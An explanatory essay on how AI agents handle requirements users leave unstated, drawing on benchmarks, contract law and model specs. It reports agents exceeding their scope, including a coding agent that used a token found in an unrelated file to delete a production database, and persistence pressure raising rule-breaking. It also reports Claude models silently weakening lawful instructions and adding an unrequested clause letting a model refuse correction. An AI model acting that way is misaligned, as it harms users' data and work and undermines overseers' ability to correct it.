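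How often agents exceeded their scope also depended on the type of system. They did so in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, 59.8% on software deployment and traffic tasks, and between 14.4% and 37.6% on the other seven types of task. The researchers attribute the two higher rates to shared settings, which affect more than the object the user has in mind. On the manager's drive, an agent might clear the old exports by setting the whole drive to delete files over two years old, which would also delete everyone else's old files.

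### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

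To do this, it needed a token, a key that lets software give commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

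The incident involved both unstated limits and missing technical protection. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* treats it as a case of unstated scope, in which the user meant the agent to stay in staging but the instruction did not enforce this. Crane does not quote his instruction, so it is unclear what it left out. He does say that the agent was working under written safety rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands, which change the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly did.

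Telling the agent to stay in staging might not have helped. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model may invent a plausible one. But if this explanation is accurate, the agent would have thought it was obeying such an instruction.

The technical gaps would have been dangerous whatever the instruction said. The token gave access to the whole account, Railway's programming interface deleted volumes without asking for confirmation, and the backups were in the same volume as the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway adds in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the company's dashboard, while deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Another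 customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the same difference to them in *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that it didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both may be partly right, because those limits restricted where a token worked, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do. A token for managing the production system's domains could apparently still have deleted the production data.

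### Limits that hold without being stated

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, regardless of the agent's instructions or its beliefs about staging. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, argue that designers should use this kind of protection much more. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no safety or security requirements. Another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The fairness objection therefore applies to much of the field, since researchers often judge agents by rules they have not stated.

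Only seven of the benchmarks stated rules specific enough to check. Hong and colleagues took the rules from two of these, for an airline booking agent and a voice assistant in a car. They also had language models write a set for a medical records assistant. A program could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. Nearly all of these 93 needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it. The enforceable share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57 rules.

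They then ran agents on tasks from all three fields. In one condition, the rules appeared only in the agent's instructions. In the other, a program also blocked any action that broke an enforceable rule. This reduced violations of those rules to zero by design, so it is more informative to ask whether the blocks stopped agents from doing their jobs.

| Field | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, instructions only | Task success, instructions only | Task success, rules enforced |
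|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car voice assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The agents completed at least as many tasks with enforcement as without it, although only the improvements for the car assistant and medical records were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the blocks helped because each came with a message explaining which rule the agent had broken, so the agent could try something else. Without a block, the agent might finish the task incorrectly without finding out. The highest rate of violations, 78%, occurred in medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent.

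These agents broke written rules much more often than those tested by Huang and colleagues, which complied in 98.7% of runs with full instructions. These agents may have had harder rules to follow. The airline agent had dozens of rules, and some customers pushed for exceptions, while the tool descriptions in the meeting task repeated the request's warning. Agents also seem most likely to break written rules when the rules prevent them from finishing a task. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), a harness that encouraged persistence raised violations from 38.9% to 68.8% on tasks that agents could not complete within the rules.

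Some limits are hard to turn into a check. Hong and colleagues could not enforce rules about tone, rules against making things up, or rules that depended on judging, for example, whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation. Enforcement is also harder for general-purpose agents, because nobody can list everything they might do. If the manager's agent has only a few tools for handling files, the company can check each one, but an agent that can run any command on her computer has many more ways to delete a file.

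For the clear-out, the company could use several protections that don't depend on what the manager remembers to write:

| Protection | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent | What somebody must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the exports folder only | Changes to the rest of the drive | Deletion of held files in the folder | Which folder the job concerns |
| Access that expires on Friday evening | Write access left open after the job | Any harm before then | When the job should end |
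| A check of each file against the register of legal holds | Deletion of files on the register | Deletion of files under a hold that nobody registered | Which files are under a hold |
| Deleted files recoverable for 30 days | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Failure of the nightly report in the meantime | Nothing about the particular files |

The check against the register is the most precise of these, but it moves the risk of forgetting from the manager to whoever maintains the register. The legal department told her about the hold in conversation, so the register may not include it. Recoverable deletion is cruder, but it protects the held files and the do-not-contact list even if nobody has thought of either. However, if the deleted files are still on the old drive after Friday's migration and the company shuts that drive down on Saturday, they will become unrecoverable before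 the 30 days are up.

Limiting an agent's access also fails if the agent can find credentials that grant more. The PocketOS agent found the token it used in a file it could read; nobody had given it the token. So when the company restricts the agent to one folder, it also has to check the files there for passwords and tokens, which years of old spreadsheets could easily contain.

Another option is to make the agent get a person's approval before it deletes anything. How well this works depends on how carefully the person reads each request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those approvals may be correct, but people who approve nearly every request can easily miss the one they should refuse. The manager would be more likely to spot a problem in one request that listed all the files than in hundreds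 of single-file requests. But if she has forgotten the hold, she may well approve the list too, unless it shows which files are on hold.

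## When the agent should fill the gap itself

Approving every action would take the manager about as long as clearing the drive herself, so for some gaps the agent should infer what she wants and proceed.

An inference is more likely to be right if the agent can find the answer in its environment, or if almost any requester would give the same answer. A wrong inference does less harm if somebody can undo the action, or if little is at stake. An agent doesn't always need all four conditions. It can choose the order of the folders without knowing what the manager prefers, because no order would harm her. Before it permanently deletes customer files, it needs strong evidence that she wants them gone. How strong depends on the expected harm of a wrong guess compared with the inconvenience of a question.

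The agent also needs stronger evidence to delete a file than to keep one, because the manager can delete a wrongly kept file on Monday but can't recover the only copy of a file the agent wrongly deleted. But if the agent keeps every file it is unsure about, she will have to pay to move years of old exports, which is what she wanted to avoid.

| Gap | What the agent can go on | Cost of a wrong guess | Should it infer? |
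|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to leave the rest of the drive alone | Nearly any requester would say yes | She can ask for more clearing later | Yes |
| Whether to keep files under a legal hold | Nearly any requester would say yes, and a register or file name may show which files | A little storage | Yes, for every hold it finds |
| Whether to keep files that a scheduled report reads | Nearly any requester would say yes, at least for now, and the scheduled jobs show which files | A little storage | Yes, once it has searched |
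| Whether to close the write access afterwards | Nearly any requester would say yes | She has to open it again | Yes |
| What counts as "old" | The company's retention policy, if it has one | Customer files lost for good | Only if the policy covers these files |
| Whether to delete or archive | "Clear out" fits both | Customer files lost for good, if it deletes | No |
| The order of work | Nothing | None | Yes |

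The agent can infer that it should keep files that are under a hold, but it can't conclude that there are no holds just because it hasn't seen one. By its own account, the PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. It could probably have checked whether that was true.

### The officious bystander

English judges face a similar question when a contract doesn't mention the point in dispute. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), a company had hired a managing director for ten years. After a takeover, the new owners changed the company's rules and removed him from the board, which ended his job. His contract did not forbid this, but he won the case. Lord Justice MacKinnon proposed imagining an officious bystander who suggests adding a term while the two sides are making their bargain. If both would have silenced him with a testy "Oh,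 of course!", the term is part of the contract although nobody wrote it down.

The test works well for requirements the manager left unsaid on purpose. If a bystander had suggested telling the agent to leave the other folders alone, she would have said "of course". The test also covers some lapses, because it depends on what she would have said if prompted, not on what she was thinking about. She forgot the legal hold, but would have agreed at once to keep the files under it.

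The agent can't fill every gap this way, because it has to think of the missing instruction itself. It could think of keeping files under a legal hold, since that would suit nearly any company. But suppose the manager had also promised the finance team to keep last March's exports, and then forgot. She would say "of course" to anyone who mentioned the promise, but an agent that has never heard of it has no reason to single out March.

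The test fails when the gap concerns something the requester did not know about. In *Spring v National Amalgamated Stevedores and Dockers Society* (1956), a union wanted to expel a docker to comply with the Bridlington Agreement, a pact among unions about recruiting each other's members. The union argued that his membership contract implicitly allowed this. The judge thought that if a bystander had mentioned the agreement when the docker joined, the docker would have answered "What's that?" The test would fail for the nightly report too, because the manager did not know about it.

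If the bystander instead asked her whether the agent should keep any file that a scheduled job still reads, she would probably say "of course", even though she doesn't know that such a file exists. The agent can therefore infer the general rule, but it has to search to find the report.

Judges apply the test strictly. In *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015), a tenant had paid a full quarter's rent in advance and then ended its lease partway through the quarter. The UK Supreme Court refused to imply a right to a refund, holding that a term does not become part of a contract merely because it seems fair or because the parties would have agreed to it if asked. An agent should be equally strict. The manager might well be pleased to find the neighbouring folders sorted by year, but she would not consider that task too obvious to mention.

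A requirement the user hasn't decided on fails the test, as it should. If the bystander suggested that "old" means more than two years, the user would want to think about it. A requirement she has delegated also fails, because she would answer "I don't care" to a suggestion about the order of the folders, but the agent should still choose an order. The test identifies requirements too obvious to state, and an agent may also settle details too trivial to matter.

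The largest difference from contract law is who applies the test. A judge hears from both sides after the dispute has arisen. An agent imagines both the bystander's question and the manager's answer, and an overconfident agent will always imagine that the manager says "of course".

### How often models guess right

*What Prompts Don't Say* measured how often language models meet requirements that nobody has stated. It studied product prompts, which developers write to work for many users, rather than agents that carry out long tasks. The models had to explain code, advise on trips or describe products for sale. For each of these three jobs, the researchers collected possible requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions about what could go wrong, and mistakes that small models actually made. Three people then picked the ones they considered important, which left 20 per job.

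Each prompt included only ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared equally often. A program or another model then checked each response against all 20 requirements. In a sample that people also checked, the model's judgments matched theirs 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement by default, which meant meeting it in at least 98% of responses. Leaving a requirement unstated lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1 points.

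The average combines very different rates for different kinds of requirement. Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. One conditional requirement was to warn travellers about the weather. The legal hold resembles a conditional requirement because it matters a great deal, but only for a few files.

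The 41.1% also depends on where the requirements came from. Models guessed 65.2% of those taken from published prompts, so developers were often stating what the model would have done anyway. Requirements drawn from models' own mistakes were bound to be harder to guess. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all now old. Of these, o3-mini guessed the most requirements, at 44.7%, and newer models probably guess more.

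An agent that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it when the prompt or model changes. When the researchers changed which other requirements a prompt stated, the rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much if it was unstated. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, this rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share of stated ones. For example, one GPT-4o update made responses 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. Such large drops were uncommon, but a developer who had never written the requirement down would have little reason to check for them.

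The manager's company could have the same problem. If its agent has always kept files with "HOLD" in their names, nobody will think to add a rule about them to the standing instructions. The next model may not make the same guess, and the company won't think to review the instructions because they haven't changed.

Stating every requirement in the prompt did not reliably help. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it contained 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, so even GPT-4o missed nearly three requirements per response on average. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models met others less often for no visible reason. For instance, GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

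The researchers then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state, and scored the results on all 20. Compared with stating 19, this raised Llama's average score by 3.8 points and roughly halved the prompts' length. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where the score rose from 83.5% to 92.2%, while the score for trip advice hardly changed.

So there is some reason to leave out what the agent will do anyway. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* similarly tells developers to revisit their standing instructions and task prompts to avoid bloated context. But the average treats every requirement as equally important, so a missing summary and a deleted legal file would each count as one failure. A requester deciding what to cut should start with the formatting instructions and keep the limits on what the agent may do.

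### Agents on a simulated phone

An agent can inspect its environment before it guesses, which a model answering a single prompt usually can't. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether agents do this. They wrote 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone, each with a simple request and unstated requirements. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The agent should notice that the phone plays different sound in each ear and switch it to mono so that both people hear everything.

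The agent could inspect the phone's settings and apps but could not ask the user anything. To pass a scenario, it had to meet every requirement on a list. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, although it met an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the scenarios about irreversible harm but passed only half of them.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected scenarios for difficulty, so the 48.3% is not an estimate of how often agents misread everyday requests. A model drafted each scenario, another model attempted it, and if the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder. People then reviewed the results and kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

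Such a filter can make a model's benchmark score much lower than its success rate on the original requests. Suppose that every leading model passes the same 800 of 1,000 requests, and the researchers discard those. If the best model passes 48% of the remaining 200, it scores 48% on the benchmark, but it has handled (800 + 96)/1,000, or about 90%, of the original requests correctly.

All the models tested now have successors, so today's best agents may do better. But later models didn't always score higher in these tests. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%.

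A requester can learn more from how agents failed than from their scores. In scenarios about archiving old documents, 68% of agents never checked the files' review status and archived documents marked "pending_legal" along with the rest. When a request implied a temporary change, such as reducing screen motion for an editing session, agents did not plan to restore the setting in 64% of cases. These omissions resemble the legal hold and the open write access, so an agent may miss the same things the manager is likely to forget. The percentages come from runs that had partly failed, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reported only patterns that recurred across several models, so ordinary rates should be lower.

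Some unstated requirements are open to dispute. In the AirPods scenario, the user's sound balance is set far to the right, and the agent passes only if it centres the balance. That makes sense for two people sharing a pair of earbuds. But balance is an accessibility setting, and a user who hears poorly in one ear may have set it off-centre deliberately. An agent that centres it and never restores it meets the requirement but may leave the user worse off.

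### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, now covers users' unstated wishes in more detail. Under the October 2025 version, models should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* added that the company expects models working as agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

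The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the document's foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of the new examples. A user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should leave the pregnancy out, although she hasn't told it to. If an officious bystander had suggested leaving it out, she would have said "of course".

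The Spec also sets a limit on inference. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can. This is easier when the model is answering than when it is acting, but the manager's agent could come close by moving the exports to a holding folder, provided somebody decides what to do with them before Friday.

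Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to unstated standards. By that measure, deleting held files because nobody forbade it would be too literal, and tidying the neighbouring folders would be too liberal. The constitution also says that Claude should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending to have done what was asked. According to Mowshowitz, the two documents differ mainly in method, since the Spec relies on principles and rules of action, while the constitution relies on character and virtue.

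Neither document shows how an agent will behave in practice. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The tests it released for compliance with the Spec covered only text conversations, and it left agents to its internal tests.

### The case against inference

An agent that fills gaps in its instructions may add requirements that nobody has. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help test whether training documents could make a model more willing to accept correction. He wanted the documents to make this willingness believable even in extreme cases, but Claude added a clause saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The experiment failed because the clause contradicted what the documents were meant to instil.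 Lundqvist learned of the clause only when he pressed Claude to explain the result. This is one user's account, but it shows how an invented requirement can spoil work without being easy to notice.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested for similar behaviour on a larger scale. He gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. The two Claude rates are hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's constitution says about watered-down results. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes, Claude admitted in about three quarters of the cases that it had substituted its own judgment.

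AlShikh's requests stated what the user wanted, so these cases did not involve gaps. But a model that changes stated instructions is unlikely to be more restrained when the user leaves something out. The problem is then also harder to catch, because the user has no written requirement to check the work against, as she would if she had listed the terms she wanted in a contract.

Inference can also lead an agent to do work that nobody asked for. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays some overdue tickets after a user asks it to "handle" a request. Paying is one way to handle the request, but the agent could also have rejected it or shown it to the user.

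Finally, people are slow to discover wrong guesses. *What Prompts Don't Say* gives a formula for the number of responses a developer must read to have a 95% chance of discovering an unstated requirement:

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here r is the share of responses to which the requirement applies, v is the share of those in which the model violates it, and n is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If the requirement applies to a fifth of responses, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation, she has to read 29 responses. If she notices only one violation in five, she has to read 149. The manager will clear the drive perhaps once a year, and she will find little to notice in a tidy folder.

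### Why agents have to infer anyway

An agent can't avoid these problems by refusing to infer, because following an instruction literally also requires an inference. An agent that deletes held files because the manager mentioned no exceptions has inferred that she wants none. That guess is worse than assuming she wants the files kept, because nearly any requester would reject it and nobody can undo the deletion. The agent also can't ask about everything, because every instruction leaves countless things unsaid.

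Many objections to letting an agent infer missing instructions are objections to letting it override people. Contract law separates the two by allowing a judge to add an obvious term where a contract is silent, but not one that contradicts what the parties wrote. Under that rule, Claude should not have added an exception to documents that were meant to hold even in extreme cases. The manager's agent can keep files under legal hold without contradicting its instructions, because the manager didn't mean "clear out the old customer exports" to cover evidence in a lawsuit.

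Paying the overdue tickets needs a different answer, since "handle" doesn't forbid it. She and her colleagues propose that an agent should act only if it can trace the action to evidence in the user's request, the descriptions of its tools or the results of its earlier steps. Before each action, their program, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether the tool suits the task, whether the details come from the available evidence, and whether that evidence supports only one reading of the request.

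On one collection of tasks, a model that was simply asked whether each action matched the user's intent misjudged 44.3% of the runs that contained a misaligned action, while ProvenanceGuard misjudged 2.1%. On another collection, the figures were 32.4% and 18.7%, and ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the runs that were going well (13.0% compared with 31.2%). An agent can therefore be stricter about its guesses without constantly stopping work.

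In the running example, such a check should stop the agent from choosing between deleting and archiving, because the evidence supports both. It would probably not protect the held files if the agent had seen no sign of the hold. The manager's request and the list of files in the folder would support each deletion, and the check tests only whether there is evidence for an action, not whether there is an unrecorded reason against it.

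## When the agent should ask

If nothing on the drive points to the legal hold, the agent can probably learn about it only from the manager. Answering "Are any of these files under a legal hold?" would take her a few minutes and might save the company a lawsuit. But the agent could ask her a hundred other questions, and she gave it the job because she was short of time, so it has to work out which questions are worth her time.

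### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with the information than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues turned this into a rule for agents in *Value of Information* (2026). The agent asks a question only when it estimates that the answer would improve the result by enough to outweigh the user's effort. They tested the rule on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and when questions were burdensome it beat them by up to 1.36 points on the study's utility scale.

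An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. If the agent asks which airline the traveller prefers, it learns something about her but nothing that helps it choose. It can choose if it asks when she has to arrive.

They also show that the most informative answer can be the least useful. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing the result of a coin toss. Before it guesses, it can learn either the result or an unrelated number drawn at random from one to eight. The number carries three bits of information and the result only one, but an agent that learns the number will still guess wrong half the time. Similarly, the manager's agent could learn a lot by asking why the company exports so many spreadsheets,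 and still not know which ones to delete.

### Comparing the costs in hours

The same reasoning can compare all three responses to a gap. Suppose the agent has a default, which is what it will do if it learns nothing more. Let p be the chance that the default breaks an unstated requirement, and L the number of hours lost if nobody catches the problem. If the agent infers, it follows the default and says nothing, so the expected cost is

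pL

If it flags, it follows the default but states its assumption. The requester reads the flag in time with probability r, which reduces the loss to L′. Reading it takes f hours whether or not anything is wrong. The expected cost is

p[(1 − r)L + rL′] + f

If it asks, the question costs c hours of the requester's time and brings out the requirement with probability q. The expected cost is

c + p(1 − q)L

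The table applies these formulas to three gaps in the clear-out: the legal hold, the layout of the agent's final report, and the names of the report's files. The values used are r = 0.6, f = 0.03 (about two minutes), c = 0.25 (15 minutes) and q = 0.95. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Gap | p | L | L′ | Infer | Flag | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 0.05 | 40 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.35 | Ask |
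| Report layout | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.27 | Flag |
| File names | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | Infer |

The agent should ask before deleting the held files, even though deleting them is 95% likely to be harmless, because a mistake would lose a week's work. It should not ask about the layout, although it has a 40% chance of getting that wrong. If it asked only when it was less than 80% sure, it would ask about the layout and delete the files without asking.

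Asking is better than inferring when c, the time lost to a question, is less than pqL, the value of the information in hours. For the hold, pqL is 1.90 hours and c is 0.25. For the layout, pqL is 0.38 hours, so a question would be better than a silent guess, but a flag would lose less time than either.

### When the agent cannot undo the act or misjudges the risk

The expected loss calculated for flagging the hold applies only if somebody can restore the deleted files in about an hour. If the deletion is permanent, reading the flag afterwards doesn't help, so L′ rises to 40 and the expected loss from flagging rises to 2.03 hours. That is slightly worse than saying nothing, because the manager spends two minutes reading the flag and still cannot recover the files. The agent would then have to ask before deleting them, or at least wait until she had read the flag.

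The agent also has to estimate p, the chance of a problem, from little evidence, and no agent can estimate the chance of an unmentioned legal hold as precisely as these decisions require. If the files are recoverable and the other numbers are unchanged, inferring has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.13%, flagging does when p is between 0.13% and 1.5%, and asking does when p is higher. If deletion is permanent, asking has a lower expected loss than inferring once p exceeds about 0.66%, or one in 150.

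The agent can still consider which error would be worse. Suppose the deletion is permanent and the agent believes that p is 0.001 when it is really 0.05. It infers, with an expected loss of 2.00 hours compared with 0.35 if it had asked, so its misjudgment wastes 1.65 hours. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks when it should have inferred and wastes about 0.21 hours. Underestimating the risk wastes nearly eight times as much time as overestimating it, so an agent that is unsure of p should lean towards asking before it permanently deletes anything.

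The agent doesn't need to estimate p for the file names. Even if its choice were certain to be wrong, the manager would lose only 12 minutes, while a question would take 15.

Current agents may not weigh L properly either. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, described earlier, agents acted almost as often when there were signs that the damage could spread. A requester who knows that a mistake would do serious damage should therefore tell the agent rather than expect it to work this out from context.

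### Whether the requester can answer

For a lapse such as the legal hold, 0.95 is a reasonable value for q, because a question that mentions holds should remind the manager. Chung and Byrne's research supports this, since players in their game stopped forgetting a step when they were given a cue just before it.

The value of q would be much lower for something the requester does not know. If the instruction came from the deputy who hasn't heard of the lawsuit, q might be only 0.1. Asking him would then lose 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 40 = 2.05 hours on average, slightly more than not asking. With recoverable files, flagging loses less time than asking once q falls below about 0.7. The formula also leaves out the harm of any false assurance the deputy might give.

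The agent can sometimes raise q by asking somebody else. The legal department knows about the hold even if the deputy doesn't.

An undecided requirement, such as the meaning of "old", mainly raises c, the burden of asking, because the manager has to make a decision before she can answer. The agent can reduce that burden by proposing a cut-off date.

A good answer is also wasted if the agent cannot use it. In a test of travel booking by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, a simulated user said that she wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the remark into a search, which failed. After training, the model treated it as a request for one airline and found a suitable trip. So q in the calculation has to be the chance that the requester supplies the requirement and the agent follows it.

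### Open and specific questions

The wording of a question also affects q. If the agent asks "Is there anything else I should know?", the manager must think of the hold unaided, which she has already failed to do once. A specific question, such as "Are any of these files under a legal hold?", gives her the reminder, but the agent can ask it only if it has thought of legal holds itself, perhaps because they were on its checklist.

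In one test, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave agents an equation to solve in modular arithmetic but left out the modulus, the number at which counting starts again from zero. Their agent asked for the modulus, learned that it was 23 and found the right answer. Agents trained by two other methods assumed a modulus and solved the wrong equation.

Specific questions did not lead to more success in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study by Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026). GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use the first quarter of the financial year or of the calendar year, and succeeded in 3% of its sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked broader ones, such as what format the user would like, and succeeded in 11%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wording. A better test would give the same model the same task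 with the same missing detail and vary only the question.

Both studies also used language models to play the user. A simulated user is given the missing information and cannot forget it, so an open question may work far better on it than on a busy manager. To find out how much a specific question helps with a lapse, researchers would need to test people who had learned the requirement days earlier.

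### How well agents ask

Pu and colleagues measured what agents gain from being able to ask questions. Their full collection, LHAW, has 285 shortened tasks: 85 from the simulated office described earlier, 100 that involve using various online tools, and 100 that involve repairing code. Agents tried each task three times without help and three times with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The user answered only questions about the missing information and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment. The table shows some of the results, counting a task as a success if at least one of the three attempts passed.

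| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success, could not ask | Success, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Online tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Online tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

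On the online-tool tasks, all three models gained a lot from asking, but GPT-5.2 needed more questions than Claude Opus 4.5 for about the same gain. The models had succeeded on 93% to 100% of these tasks when no information was missing, so asking reversed only part of the drop in success. On code repair, the two models that seldom or never asked gained nothing.

Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive a question seemed. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts at the online-tool tasks, it asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. It asked 186 when it was told neither.

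Asking more questions had diminishing returns. The agent's average progress on a task rose by 16.7 percentage points with the 124 questions to the executive, 23.3 points with the 186 questions, and 25.6 points with the 266. The last 80 questions therefore added only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. If each question took 15 minutes to answer, the first 124 would take 31 hours and add as much progress as completing about 50 tasks, or 37 minutes per task. The last 80 would take 20 hours and add the equivalent of about seven tasks, or nearly three hours per task. Whether they were worth asking depends on the value of a finished task.

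*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of asking, because the agent can't see all the gaps at the start. People added three to five gaps to each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks, 1,131 gaps in all. Of these, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One database task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, with "quick" left undefined, much like the manager's "old". The researchers kept a task only if models almost never passed it without help and at least one model nearly always passed it when given all the answers.

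Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, which supplied the missing information only if the question aimed at a real gap. To any other question it replied "irrelevant question". The researchers scored the questions by precision P, the share that aimed at a real gap, and recall R, the share of the gaps that the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This measure gives precision and recall equal weight, unlike the F2 score used for the legal questions. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.08, so it scores only 0.145.

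Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask. It resolved 61.2% of the gaps, more than any other model tested. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% and resolved 14.0% of the gaps. The drops are this large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent that independently resolved each of four gaps with a probability of 0.61 would resolve all four only about 14% of the time.

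No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill gaps with a standard guess, whereas they more easily notice when a business definition is missing. Claude sometimes recognised a gap and noted that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

Models have improved quickly since then. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard for December 2026 lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, apparently the percentage of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3, up from an average of about 24% in the original paper, so changes in the testing may explain some of the rise. Even so, the best models pass about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard.

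### Teaching agents when to ask

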